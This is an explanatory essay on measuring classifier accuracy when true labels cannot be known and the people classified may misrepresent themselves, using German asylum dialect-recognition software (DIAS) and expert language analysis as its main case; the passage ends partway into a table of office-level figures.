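# Validating classifiers when true labels cannot be known and the people classified may misrepresent themselves

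## What an accuracy figure needs and what is missing here

A classifier is anything that sorts cases into categories, such as a spam filter, a doctor reading an X-ray, or a program that assigns a voice to a dialect. Validating a classifier means finding out how often it is right, usually by running it on cases with known answers. But some classifiers judge facts that nobody can check, about people who may gain by answering falsely. Asylum offices face this problem when an applicant has no papers, and AI developers face a version of it when they ask whether a model is telling the truth.

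In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man without papers applies for asylum in Germany and says he is Syrian. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) tests his speech with its dialect recognition software, DIAS. He describes a picture over the telephone for at least two minutes, the minimum given in BAMF's staff tutorial, *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022). The software returns probabilities of 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi, an example taken from Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). Levantine is the Arabic spoken in western Syria, so the result counts against him. BAMF's internal instruction, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, requires that the report go into his file and that the interviewer let him explain the contradiction. He answers that he grew up in Kuwait, where his father worked. The interviewer decides whether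 to believe him, but no document ever turns up, and nobody learns whether the software was right.

The *true label* of the man's case is whether his claim is true, and it exists even if no one can find it out. A *flag* is an output meaning that a person's claim does not fit the evidence, and his recording produced one. To score the flag, someone has to substitute something for the true label, such as the office's decision, a linguist's verdict or a court's ruling. That substitute is the *reference standard*, a term from medicine. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) defines a "gold standard" as a reference standard that never errs. Even in medicine, most conditions have no single error-free test, as *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) notes.

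Whether a judgement counts as correct can depend on what is substituted for the true label. In a case before the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2025), an administrative court, a couple said they came from the Aleppo region. Two interpreters, working without software, thought their dialect did not fit, and the couple's identity cards proved to be forgeries. BAMF rejected the claim. At the court hearing, the couple explained that people spoke that way in their home village of seven or eight houses. The judge also thought their speech might have changed during more than ten years in Turkey, which they had already told BAMF about. A third interpreter found their dialect plausible for the area, and the judge was convinced that they were Syrian. The first two interpreters were therefore right if judged by BAMF's decision but wrong if judged by the court's. BAMF's decision is an especially poor substitute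 because BAMF relied on the interpreters' remarks in reaching it, which made agreement more likely.

The court's ruling is better informed, but it can still be wrong. VG Regensburg's *Gewährung eines Abschiebeverbots für eine syrische Frau* (2026) concerns a woman who left Syria at seven and could not name its capital. BAMF called her origin unresolved. The judge was convinced that she was Syrian and noted that German law does not require papers to prove nationality. That is a sensible way to decide a case, but if such rulings are used as labels to measure a classifier's accuracy, the labels have an unknown error rate.

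### A thousand cases with known answers

Suppose somebody does know the truth about 1,000 applicants. The counts below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), recast here as asylum claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

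The *share of false claims*, *p*, which statisticians call prevalence, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The *detection rate*, *s*, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of false claims that the software flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-flag rate*, *a*, is the share of true claims that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-flag rate. Each rate uses the counts from one row of the table, so nobody can compute either without knowing which row each applicant belongs in.

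Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here it is 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%. This figure doesn't show how the 110 errors divide between missed false claims and wrongly flagged true ones. Software with the same accuracy could catch every false claim and wrongly flag 110 honest people, or miss all 100 false claims and wrongly flag only 10. The difference matters to applicants with true claims, since a false flag may help to send a refugee back. Software that never flagged anybody would be more accurate than either, at 90%. Baygin and colleagues note that when only 1% of cases are positive, a rule that never gives a positive answer is 99% accurate.

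The reason is plain from the formula:

accuracy = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

Accuracy is the average of a classifier's performance on true and false claims, weighted by how common each is. When nine in ten applicants are honest, their claims carry nine tenths of the weight, so a high score can hide poor performance on false claims. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) starts from the same problem. An evaluator deciding whether to use a model that scores 99% on a public benchmark still needs both of its error rates.

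An interviewer with a flagged file wants a different figure, the probability that this person's claim is false. In the table it is 80 out of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flagged people told the truth. This probability changes with the share of false claims, even if the software stays the same. Using the same two rates, Baygin and colleagues calculated that it falls from 89% when half of all cases are positive to 0.8% when one in a thousand is.

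### Three ways to lack a label

People say "there is no ground truth" about three quite different situations, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

Sometimes the label exists but the record of it contains errors, which are called *label noise*. For example, a school secretary might type a pupil's birthday as 12 March when the certificate has 21 March. Rechecking the certificate corrects the error, but where nobody can recheck every record, it helps to know how often the records are wrong. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, works through the example of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. In the final data from its authorisation study, it missed 15.4% of the people whom a laboratory PCR test had found positive. But PCR misses infections too. Suppose that PCR finds 90% of infected people and never gives a false positive.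 The rapid test then found 84.6% of that 90%, which is about 76% of everyone infected. The other 10% of infected people are among those with negative PCR results. The rapid test's true miss rate would be 23.9% if it missed all of them and 20% if it caught as many as the data allow, both higher than the published 15.4%.

Sometimes nobody can observe the label at all. A family finds an old photograph of a baby and wonders which of their twin great-aunts it shows. Nobody has a motive to lie, but both twins are dead and nobody wrote on the back, so the family cannot check a guess. In other cases, the label exists but arrives late. Obradović notes that a common reference standard for Alzheimer's disease is an examination of the brain after death. That is too late to help the patient, but a researcher can still use it to score a test.

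Sometimes the person who supplies the label gains by falsifying it. For example, a fifteen-year-old tells a cinema cashier that he is eighteen, and the cashier will not see the birth certificate that would show his real age. The errors are all in one direction, because nobody needs to claim to be younger to see the film. They also change in response to the check. If the cashier starts to judge age by voice, the boy will lower his. A secretary's typing errors do not adapt in this way, so methods built for label noise can fail badly when people are trying to deceive the classifier.

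All three may apply at once to the man with the telephone receiver. Somebody may have filed a training recording under the wrong dialect, no paper records where he comes from, and some applicants lie. Applicants have a reason to claim to be Syrian, because in 2024 Germany gave some form of protection to practically every Syrian whose application it examined on its merits. When BAMF announced its pilot, *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017) reported official concern that people from other Arab countries were claiming to be Syrian. The best-known impostor, Franco A., was a German far-right extremist who posed as a Syrian and received protection. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research counts the scandal among the pressures behind the software's introduction.

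His case is a rare one in which the truth came out. Building a test from such cases alone would be a mistake, because it would leave out the impostors who were never exposed. Falsified evidence also doesn't always mean a false claim. The couple in Bremen said they had obtained their papers through a third party because the Turkish authorities demanded some. The judge accepted both that their cards were forged and that they were Syrian.

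### Why a count of flags cannot reveal accuracy

An office without true labels would see only the bottom row of the table above, which counts 170 applicants flagged and 830 not flagged. The same row would appear if the software were perfect, with all 170 flagged applicants lying and all the others honest. It would also appear if nobody lied and the software flagged 170 honest people, or if those 170 were the only honest applicants and the software was wrong about all 1,000.

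Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, counts the possible scorings for a small test in which a classifier puts four of ten items in one category and six in the other. Anywhere from none to all of the four decisions may be right, which gives five possibilities, and the other six decisions give seven in the same way. Together they allow 35 scorings, down from 286 before the classifier's answers were seen. The answers therefore rule out most scorings, but those that remain still range from entirely right to entirely wrong. The same arithmetic for the thousand applicants gives 171 times 831, or 142,101 scorings.

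Recording more applicants would not help. With a million recordings, the office would know the share of flagged applicants very precisely but would still not know who had lied. A change in the number of flags is also hard to interpret. If flags fell from 170 to 120, fewer people might be lying, or the same number might be lying better.

A quantity is *identifiable* when the available data and stated assumptions fix it to a single value. The share of applicants flagged is identifiable from the flags, but the detection rate, the false-flag rate and the share of false claims are not, because one observed number cannot determine three unknown ones. Obradović uses the term partial identification for cases where the data and assumptions only narrow a quantity to a range. The range for the rapid test, 20% to 23.9%, is narrow enough to act on. Flags alone leave the accuracy of the dialect software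 anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### What has to come from outside

Every way of estimating accuracy therefore requires information beyond the flags. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reviewed 209 articles on evaluating medical tests when a gold standard is missing for some or all patients. Some methods they found use a gold standard on part of the sample. Others use a reference standard with known error rates or combine several imperfect tests.

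The most direct addition is a set of cases with known answers. Testers could run the software on speakers whose origins they have verified, some speaking truthfully and some posing, and measure its detection rate and false-flag rate. They could then use those rates to estimate the true share of posers from the share flagged. Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to make this correction for screening tests, a method that *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes as relying on known sensitivity and specificity. The corrected share is the share flagged minus the false-flag rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-flag rate. For the table, that is (17% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 10%, which matches the true share.

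This estimate depends on knowing the false-flag rate among real applicants, which may differ from the rate measured in testing. Suppose the testers measured a rate of 10% on people recorded soon after leaving home, but the rate among real applicants, many of whom have lived abroad for years, is 15%. The same 170 flags would then imply that about 3% of claims are false. If the testers still used 10%, they would report more than three times as many false claims as there were.

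Researchers who use AI models to grade other AI models face the same correction problem, but it is easier for them because people can supply labels when they can answer the question. The simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) pair 2,000 machine verdicts with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Even 20 trustworthy labels may be hard to get for applicants without documents.

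Further judges are another source of information. When several classifiers assess the same cases, the pattern of their agreements and disagreements carries information that a single count lacks. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) estimated performance by combining several classifiers with a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. The error was about a fifth of that from the labelled cases alone. But extra judges help only to the extent that they do not make the same mistakes. BAMF treated the agreement of its two interpreters in the Bremen case as confirmation. If both had the speech of Aleppo city in mind and neither knew the villages, the second opinion added very little.

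The remaining option is to assume something about how people behave, such as that applicants in a certain group have no reason to lie, or that liars will not rehearse once they know about the check. The danger is that an assumption can determine a figure as exactly as data can. Someone who assumes that no applicant lies can read a false-flag rate of 17% from the table's bottom row, while someone who assumes that the software never flags an honest person can conclude from the same 170 flags that at least 17% of applicants are lying.

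## Deciding what the label means: language analysis in asylum cases

Suppose the man who described a picture to DIAS is a Syrian citizen, as he claimed, but grew up in Kuwait. Then the software correctly classified his speech as Gulf Arabic, but the flag on his claim to be Syrian was wrong. Whoever scores his case has to choose whether the true label is his dialect or his nationality. Linguists have argued over that choice for more than twenty years, because human analysts were judging asylum seekers' speech long before software did.

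Their work is called language analysis for the determination of origin, or LADO. Wilson (2016), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, traces it to 1993, when Sweden's immigration authority opened a language section. Asylum applications were rising in much of Europe, and officials suspected that many applicants did not qualify. By 1998 the section was operating as a company, Eqvator, and Switzerland had a state unit called LINGUA. The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) founded its own bureau in 1999. Two more Swedish firms followed, Sprakab in 2000 and Verified in 2004. De Taalstudio, a Dutch company founded in 2003, mostly works on cases where an applicant contests an official analysis. Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*, reports that by 2022 seven EU states and Switzerland were using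 LADO and six more states were considering it. Britain buys its analyses from the Swedish firms, and in 2012 its Home Office estimated that it used them in about 5% of asylum cases.

### From a recording to a verdict

In *Duly verified?*, Matras (2018) studied fifty reports that Verified wrote for the Home Office between 2015 and 2017, all on people who said they were Syrian. Each began with a recorded telephone or Skype interview, typically a little over twenty minutes long. The interviewer, who usually came from Syria, asked applicants to speak their home language and to leave out names and anything about their asylum claim. The applicants then described their town, family and work, and the local food and festivals. In the Netherlands, by contrast, an official and an interpreter hold an interview of about 45 minutes, and neither takes part in the analysis.

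An analyst then searches the recording for features that vary by region. Some are differences in pronunciation. Where formal Arabic has a *q*, a speaker from eastern Syria tends to say *g*, while people in Cairo and in many Syrian cities use a glottal stop, a catch in the throat. Others are grammatical, such as the word for "not" in "not hungry", which is *mu* in Syria and Iraq but *miš* in Egypt and Palestine. The analyst also looks at vocabulary, such as the word for "tomato", which is *banadora* in Syria and *tamatim* in Egypt. Norway's technical specifications of 2010, which Wilson summarises, require at least five features of pronunciation, three of word formation and three of sentence structure, with three examples of each from the recording.

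The analyst compares these features with how people speak in the place the applicant named, using dialect atlases, grammars and the knowledge of native speakers. The conclusion is graded, and for British cases Verified uses seven steps, from +3 (the speech is certainly consistent with the claimed linguistic community) to −3 (it certainly is not). The Home Office gets a provisional answer within about half an hour of the interview and a full report within five working days.

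### Speech and citizenship

Nineteen linguists wrote in the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the use of language analysis* (2004) that speech can sometimes show where a person was *socialised*, meaning where he learned how to be a member of a local society. They added that a conclusion about his "linguistic community" does not establish his citizenship, because nationality is a political or bureaucratic status with no necessary connection to language. The Dutch service, IND, now takes the same view. *CELIA*, its page about a project to develop shared European methods, describes language as evidence of the community that raised someone, and warns that this may not match his nationality if he moved away young.

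Refugee law, however, is concerned with nationality. Manzotti explains that an office must assess the danger to an applicant in his country of nationality or, if he is stateless, in the country where he used to live. She suggests more direct evidence, such as his birthplace, his parents' nationality and his attempts to get papers. Where such evidence is missing, officials tend to use upbringing as a proxy for citizenship. The introduction to UK Visas and Immigration's *Language analysis* (2013), guidance for asylum staff last updated in October 2025, links the two by describing cases where nationality is in dispute and staff need to establish a "true place of origin". Matras found that the Home Office invariably read Verified's conclusions about a linguistic community as conclusions about where the applicant came from.

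Most people grow up in their country of nationality, so using where they grew up in place of their nationality does them no harm. But asylum offices order language analysis for doubtful cases, which probably include many people with complicated lives.

### Hard cases

The most obvious difficulty is that language varieties cross borders. Hazaras speak the same variety of Persian in Afghanistan and in Pakistan, so their speech may reveal a region but not which state they lived in. The same is true of many Kurds. Verified counted it against one man from north-eastern Syria that he used a plain *x* (the sound at the end of "loch") in a word where it expected *xw*, which it took as a sign of the Kurdish spoken across the border in Iraq. Matras checked the contrast in a database of recordings that his team had collected. In the locations he lists, speakers in two of five Iraqi places and four of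 eight Syrian ones used the plain *x* in the word for "food". Verified's Syrian interviewer had also used both pronunciations in one sentence.

That error also shows how the analysis of a minority language can go wrong. Nobody had published a description of the Kurdish dialects of Syria, so Verified relied on an article about a neighbouring dialect. The article's data came from a single speaker, who was from Turkey. Verified treated a form recorded outside Syria as one that Syrians do not use.

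Families can also speak more than one variety of a language. Matras (2025), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, describes a seventeen-year-old from Qamishli in northern Syria, where people speak the Kurmanji variety of Kurdish. After he had talked in Kurmanji for about five minutes, Verified's interviewer told him to continue in his "mother tongue", which in Kurdish means the language of your mother. The boy hesitated, because his mother was from Iraq and had spoken Sorani, a different variety, to him. When the interviewer refused to help, he took the instruction literally and switched to Sorani. Verified reported that he could not speak Kurmanji and that his speech was certainly inconsistent with his claim. The Home Office refused him asylum, then withdrew the decision after seeing a full transcript.

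An applicant's speech may also reflect places they lived after leaving home. Maryns (2004), in *Identifying the asylum speaker*, had already questioned how far Belgian analyses of this kind were valid, partly through the case of a Kurd who had moved from Turkey to Iraq. Of the 25 Arabic recordings that Matras studied, 11 contained distinctively Egyptian forms, and at least five of the applicants said they had left Syria by the age of fourteen and spent years in Egypt. One of them, also seventeen, had left a village near Damascus at thirteen, lived in Egypt for two years and was sharing a flat with an Egyptian. He said "you bring" with a Cairo *g* and at once corrected himself to the Syrian sound. The correction is consistent with his being either a Syrian with Egyptian habits who was trying to speak as he thought the interviewer wanted, or an Egyptian trying to pass as Syrian.

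Speakers also adapt to whoever is questioning them. Multilingual Manchester's *Language analysis in asylum applications* notes in its advice to applicants that people tend to be more formal with a stranger. Formal Arabic shares some forms with the Arabic spoken in Cairo. A man from Aleppo ended everyday words such as "school" and "year" in *-e*, as Syrians do, but used *-a* in more formal phrases such as "the closest city to us". Verified counted the *-a* endings as support for an origin in Cairo. But people in Cairo use only *-a*, so the mixture was evidence against an origin there.

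### The guidelines and their critics

The 2004 guidelines were meant to prevent such mistakes. The signatories wrote that linguists should advise governments but leave the decision to them. Before looking at a border case, an analyst should be able to name the features that reliably separate the varieties, and should be prepared to conclude that language cannot settle the matter. Only linguists with up-to-date expertise in the particular language should do the analysis. They should express their certainty in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", never as a percentage, because the analysis does not produce the statistics needed to calculate one.

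Eleven professional associations endorsed the document, but Wilson doubts that it represented the field. Of the nineteen signatories, eleven had no direct experience of LADO, two worked for De Taalstudio, and none came from the Dutch service or the Swedish firms, which were already using native speakers without degrees in linguistics. The signatories also offered no evidence that the analysts they recommended made fewer errors. That complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the agencies, which had published very little about their own analysts' accuracy.

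The advice against percentages is sensible for an individual report, since an analyst who writes "95%" without data is guessing. But if analysts choose from a fixed list of phrases, a tester can still count how often "highly likely" is right for speakers whose background is known. Free wording makes this much harder. Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP* (LAAP is another name for LADO), collected the conclusions of one expert who worked on contested Dutch cases. The conclusions ranged from being "absolutely sure" to inclining towards "the charitable interpretation", and hardly any two used the same words.

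### Who should listen

The requirement for qualified linguists started the field's longest dispute. The guidelines compare a native speaker to a fine tennis player who cannot explain which muscles move in a serve. A native speaker may know at once that a voice sounds foreign but be unable to say why, or to tell a neighbouring dialect from an imitation. Matras quotes a native-speaker analyst who said an applicant's "melody", dialect and accent proved he was "pure" Egyptian, but who gave no example that anyone else could check.

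Defenders of native speakers reply that an outsider with a doctorate may miss fine differences of sound and intonation that a local person hears immediately. Wilson adds that degrees and publications do not prove that someone has a good ear. Native speakers are also a practical choice, since for many languages no suitable academic exists or is available. In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics took a middle position, endorsing educated native speakers working under the guidance of linguists. The Dutch service recruits native speakers, tests and trains them, and has a linguist check and co-sign every report.

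The value of pairing a native speaker with a linguist depends on what the linguist contributes. None of the fourteen people who wrote the fifty reports Matras examined knew Arabic or Kurdish. In one Sprakab case he describes, the applicant came from a village two kilometres inside Syria and had fled to Iraq at eight. The native speaker was from Armenia, had never been to Syria and knew no Arabic. Sprakab nonetheless found it implausible that the applicant was Syrian, partly because his Kurdish lacked a clear Arabic influence. A second analysis found several Arabic loanwords in his speech.

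Verified responded in a news item, *Language analysis still under strain*, that Matras was himself assessing Arabic and Kurdish without being a native speaker of either. Matras replied that nobody disputes the value of native speakers, and that his own team included several with postgraduate training in the dialects of their languages. He objects to relying on native speakers without a linguist who knows the language, which he thinks agencies do because it is cheap. His opponents partly agree that money is a problem. The Home Office paid about £1.2 million for 4,760 reports between 2014 and 2017, or roughly £252 each. Hoskin and colleagues put the true cost of comparable forensic work at £700 to £1,400 and want the price per report at least doubled.

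The only way to learn how often an analyst is wrong is to test the analyst on speakers of known origin, whether the analyst's expertise comes from a diploma or from growing up in Damascus. Anyone designing such a test would also have to decide what question to ask, because native speakers and dialect specialists may be answering different ones. A native speaker may be judging whether the voice sounds like one of his own people, which could mean his village, region or whole country. A dialect specialist is more likely to ask which places share the speaker's set of dialect features.

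### One hypothesis or two

Verified tested each recording against two hypotheses, the applicant's stated place of origin and an alternative. In the reports that Matras studied, the alternative for Arabic speakers was always Cairo, and for Kurmanji speakers it was nearly always the dialect of northern Iraq and the neighbouring part of Turkey. He argues that this forced people with mixed speech into one of two categories, and that it was unclear how Verified weighed the evidence. In one case Verified marked 13 of 23 features, and 24 of 45 examples, as consistent with the applicant's home in Syria, but concluded that his speech was "most likely inconsistent" with it. Verified may have given some features more weight than others, but it did not say so.

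Matras prefers to begin without a fixed alternative and see where the features overlap on a dialect map. *Miš* for "not" is consistent with Egypt, Palestine and several other places. If the speaker also says *g* where a Palestinian would say *j*, that rules out Palestine and makes Egypt likely. For a man from Daraa in southern Syria, Matras also had about a hundred set phrases recorded and compared them with samples from Daraa and Cairo. The man's recordings closely matched the Daraa samples, although Verified had leaned towards Cairo.

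Hoskin and colleagues think that dropping the rival hypothesis is a mistake in logic. Speech that fits a claim may fit other explanations equally well, and an expert who looks only for a fit is liable to find one. The strength of the evidence comes from a comparison, which forensic scientists write as a *likelihood ratio*:

strength = probability of this speech if the claim is true ÷ probability of this speech if the alternative is true

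Suppose 90% of people who grew up in Damascus use a certain form, against 3% in Cairo and 90% in Amman. If the alternative is Cairo, the ratio is 30 and the form strongly supports the applicant's claim to be from Damascus, but if the alternative is Amman, the ratio is 1 and the form gives it no support. Hoskin and colleagues are right that an analyst needs an alternative. But the example also supports Matras's objection to using the same one for everybody, because a standard alternative can make weak evidence look strong. Hoskin and colleagues do not defend Verified on every point. The firm says it formulates an alternative only after finding the applicant's claim implausible, whereas they say analysts should make the comparison from the start, including in reports that support the applicant.

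They could not check Matras's examples because he declined to release the data, citing confidentiality and Hoskin's former affiliations. All fifty reports in his sample had gone against the applicant, and all fifty applicants had appealed, so the sample shows how Verified's analyses can fail but not how often they do.

The argument about method reflects a disagreement about what the label means. Matras wants the analyst to ask whether a person's speech fits his whole life story, including the years in Egypt and the flatmate. Hoskin and colleagues want to test only the *primary place of socialisation*, roughly where he grew up, and warn that a life story can change to fit the evidence. In a Dutch case, a woman said she was an Assyrian Christian who had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji. The official analyst found non-native features in her Kurmanji. The expert who re-examined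 the recording worked from a letter that added a claim she had not originally made, that she "may have spoken Assyrian in her childhood", and concluded that her speech was consistent with her account.

If the label is "speech fits the account", an applicant or a lawyer can make it true by amending the account, so a high accuracy score would be weak evidence of who was honest. Yet an analyst who ignores where applicants have lived since leaving home will flag a boy who left Damascus at thirteen. One possible solution is to compare two full histories, for example "lived near Damascus until thirteen, then in Egypt" and "grew up in Egypt and never lived in Syria". Hoskin and colleagues doubt that anyone has the recordings needed to tell such histories apart, since many people with similar lives would have to be recorded before and after they moved. If they are right, the correct conclusion about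 the boy may be that his speech cannot show which history is true.

The confusion over labels may also explain why official analysts and the experts who re-examine their cases often disagree. Maaike Verrips, the director of De Taalstudio, estimated in 2010 that the two agree only 30% to 60% of the time. Hoskin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to experts answering different questions. If one expert asks whether a man grew up in Aleppo and another asks whether his speech could fit his story, they can reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

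### Writing the label down

The effect of choosing the wrong label can be large even when the analyst is perfect. Imagine 1,000 people who all claim to be Syrian nationals, with these invented numbers:

| | Grew up in Syria | Grew up elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian nationals | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Not Syrian nationals | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

An analyst who judges upbringing with 100% accuracy flags the 160 people who grew up elsewhere. When the same flags are used to judge nationality, accuracy falls to 90%. They correctly identify 100 of 140 false claims, a detection rate of 71%, and wrongly flag 60 of 860 true ones, a false-flag rate of 7%. More training for the analyst would not prevent these errors, because they come from using upbringing to answer a question about nationality.

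Wilson reports that in an early evaluation, Eqvator and the Swedish authorities looked at people whom Sweden had refused asylum and sent to the country named by the language analysis. They counted the analysis as correct if that country let the person in. In 1996, 78 of 90 analyses (87%) met this test. But the figure measures the decisions of border officials, who may admit someone from elsewhere or turn away one of their own citizens, so it could be higher or lower than the share of people whose upbringing the analysts had placed correctly.

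A label must be specific enough for two testers to apply it in the same way. "From Syria" is too vague. "Lived in Syria without a break until the age of twelve, according to school records" would be specific enough, provided the testers also decide beforehand how to label children who grew up in two countries and whether to accept "cannot tell" as an answer for a border village. A boy who left Damascus at thirteen counts as having grown up in Syria if the age limit is twelve, but not if it is sixteen, so changing the limit could change an analyst's score even if the analyst's conclusions stay the same.

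## Reading the figures an authority publishes: German dialect software

DIAS predicts the broad dialect group that a recording belongs to, which is a narrower label than upbringing or nationality. German officials publish two kinds of figure about the software. The *recognition rate* is the share of test recordings that the software assigns to the right dialect group, and it was about 87% for Arabic in 2023. The second figure is the share of reports that did not support the applicant's claim, which was 19% in the first half of that year. Both are easy to mistake for the detection rate or the false-flag rate, but neither figure is either of those.

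### From a recording to a list of probabilities

After the applicant describes the picture, DIAS compares the recording with its *language models*, which here are statistical summaries of how speakers of each dialect talk. According to Verfassungsblog, the comparison covers the sound of the voice, how often each speech sound occurs, and sentence structure. The software also checks whether the recording contains enough speech and little enough noise. If it doesn't, staff should repeat the recording, according to BAMF's tutorial.

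BAMF bought most of the recordings used for the models, chiefly from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Much of what is public about them comes from the federal government's written answers to members of parliament. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) reports over 8,000 validated samples in the Arabic models. The Consortium's package of Levantine speech cost €3,721.62.

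The software gives a probability for each dialect. The Bundesregierung's later answer, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023), lists five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), plus Dari (Afghan Persian) and Farsi (Iranian Persian). For any other speech, the report should read "other language" or "other dialect".

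If a report gives a probability of 85% for Gulf Arabic, that does not necessarily mean that 85% of people with such a report speak Gulf Arabic. To measure the software's accuracy, someone would have to collect many such reports on speakers whose dialect is known and count how often the software was right.

### A sudden fall in use

BAMF uses the software much less than it used to. The counts below come from *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), the Bundesregierung's answer dated 20 November. The last column divides the first count by the second.

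| Year | DIAS runs | First asylum applications | Runs per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28,595 | 217,774 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 43,231 | 329,120 | 13.1 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 229,751 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 2,942 | 113,236 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 2,983 | 56,942 | 5.2 |

Applications fell too, but not nearly fast enough to explain the drop in 2024. In April 2023 BAMF stopped testing people whose first language is Pashto, which officials said was to process the large number of Afghan applications faster. The members of parliament who asked about the software found this surprising, since the government describes it as a tool that makes officials' work easier.

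The end of testing for Pashto speakers cannot explain the drop either, because the drop came later. BAMF ran the software 22,947 times in the first half of 2023, which leaves about 20,000 runs for the second half, when it was no longer testing Pashto speakers. In the first half of 2024, it ran the software only 2,431 times.

Five offices, in Heidelberg, Schwerin, Braunschweig, Halberstadt and Leipzig, made 86% of all runs in 2024. Their use had fallen by about a fifth since 2023, while use at all the other offices combined had fallen by 98%. Gießen went from about 3,300 runs to about a dozen. Most offices seem to have stopped using the software, but it is unclear why. By 2026 some had started again, and the five offices' share had fallen to 40%.

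Comparing results across these years therefore means comparing different offices and applicants. Algerians, for example, accounted for 2% of runs in 2023 and 16% in 2026.

### What the recognition rate measures

In 2018 the German government explained how BAMF arrived at its success rate. BAMF tested the software on several hundred Arabic recordings that language experts had validated. It kept these recordings out of the language models, because software can do very well on recordings that were used to build it. Technical and language experts also spot-checked reports from real cases against the recordings, and the government said their findings agreed with the test results.

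The reference standard was therefore an expert's judgment of which dialect was spoken. This is a reasonable way to test dialect recognition, but it does not establish whether applicants told the truth about where they came from.

The published rates for Arabic rose from about 80% in 2017 to 87% after further training of the models in 2023, but not steadily. In 2018 the rate was about 85%, and Levantine, the dialect group that mattered most to BAMF, scored over 90%. BAMF (2022) again gave about 85% in July 2022, in reply to a freedom-of-information request. But Riemer, Rau and Schalast (2026), in *Registration of the asylum application*, cite a government answer from the following month that put the rate at around 80%.

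A rise from 85% to 87% could be due to chance, unless BAMF ran both versions on the same recordings. If the true rate is 85% and the test set has 300 recordings, the measured rate will often be off by two points and occasionally by four. Rates for single dialects are even less certain. If 60 of the recordings were Levantine, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight points.

The average also depends on the mix of dialects in the test. Suppose Levantine scored 91% in 2018 and made up half of the recordings. The other dialects would then have averaged 79%, given the overall rate of 85%. If Levantine made up only a fifth, the others would have averaged 83.5%. The overall figure is a poor guide to the rate for Maghrebi, which an Algerian applicant would want to know.

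The published figure is no guide for Afghans. BAMF added Farsi, Dari and Pashto to the software in July 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reports that Mark Liberman, the director of the Linguistic Data Consortium, considered it "probably pretty much hopeless" to draw sharp lines between the three in everyday speech, though he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages. The test results were better than his comment suggests. Riemer and colleagues give recognition rates of about 73% for Dari and 77% for Pashto, which still means that the software got about a quarter of the test recordings wrong. Afghans made up 34% of the people it analysed in 2026.

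### "No error rate" and a missing evaluation

When members of parliament asked for the error rate in 2018, the German government answered with the success rate of 85%. In 2022, BAMF wrote that there was no "error rate" in the sense asked about, because a DIAS result is only a hint that the interviewer takes into account. The government gave the same answer in 2023.

The reason is weak, because a hint can be wrong. Software that recognises 87% of test recordings fails to recognise the other 13%, however officials use the result. A better argument for the same conclusion is that BAMF cannot calculate how often the software is wrong about real applicants, because it does not know where they come from.

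BAMF could still have people check recordings of applicants by ear. The 2018 answer describes such spot checks, but in 2022 BAMF said that neither native speakers nor linguists re-examine DIAS's analyses. Perhaps it meant only that nobody does so routinely. If doubts remain after an interview, BAMF can commission an outside expert, who works from a new recording of about 30 minutes. It would be useful to compare these second opinions with the DIAS results, but the Bundesregierung says that nobody counts them, and they would cover only the most doubtful cases.

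BAMF originally expected results from an independent evaluation in the second quarter of 2018. In December of that year the government said that no scientific study was under way but that it planned one, and in July 2022 BAMF still described an evaluation as planned. The Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, a university in BAMF's home city, carried one out in 2024. Verfassungsblog reported that, as of June 2026, the paper with its results had not been published and had no publication date.

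### What staff recorded about applicants

The second kind of figure comes from real cases. Between September 2017 and mid-November 2018, BAMF added 6,285 DIAS reports on Arabic speakers to its case files. For 2,333 of them, staff had entered by hand whether the report supported the applicant's account of his origin. In 427 of these (18.3%), it did not.

The other 3,952 reports had no entry. The German government said this was mainly because staff make the entry only after the interview, which may take place long after the recording. If all of these reports supported the applicants, the share of flags would be 6.8%, and if none did, it would be 69.7%. Neither extreme is likely, but the coded reports were hardly a random sample, since the office in Suhl had coded 292 of its 316 reports and the one in Gießen only 44 of 538.

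The offices that did code their reports got very different results:

| Office | Reports coded | Did not support the claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
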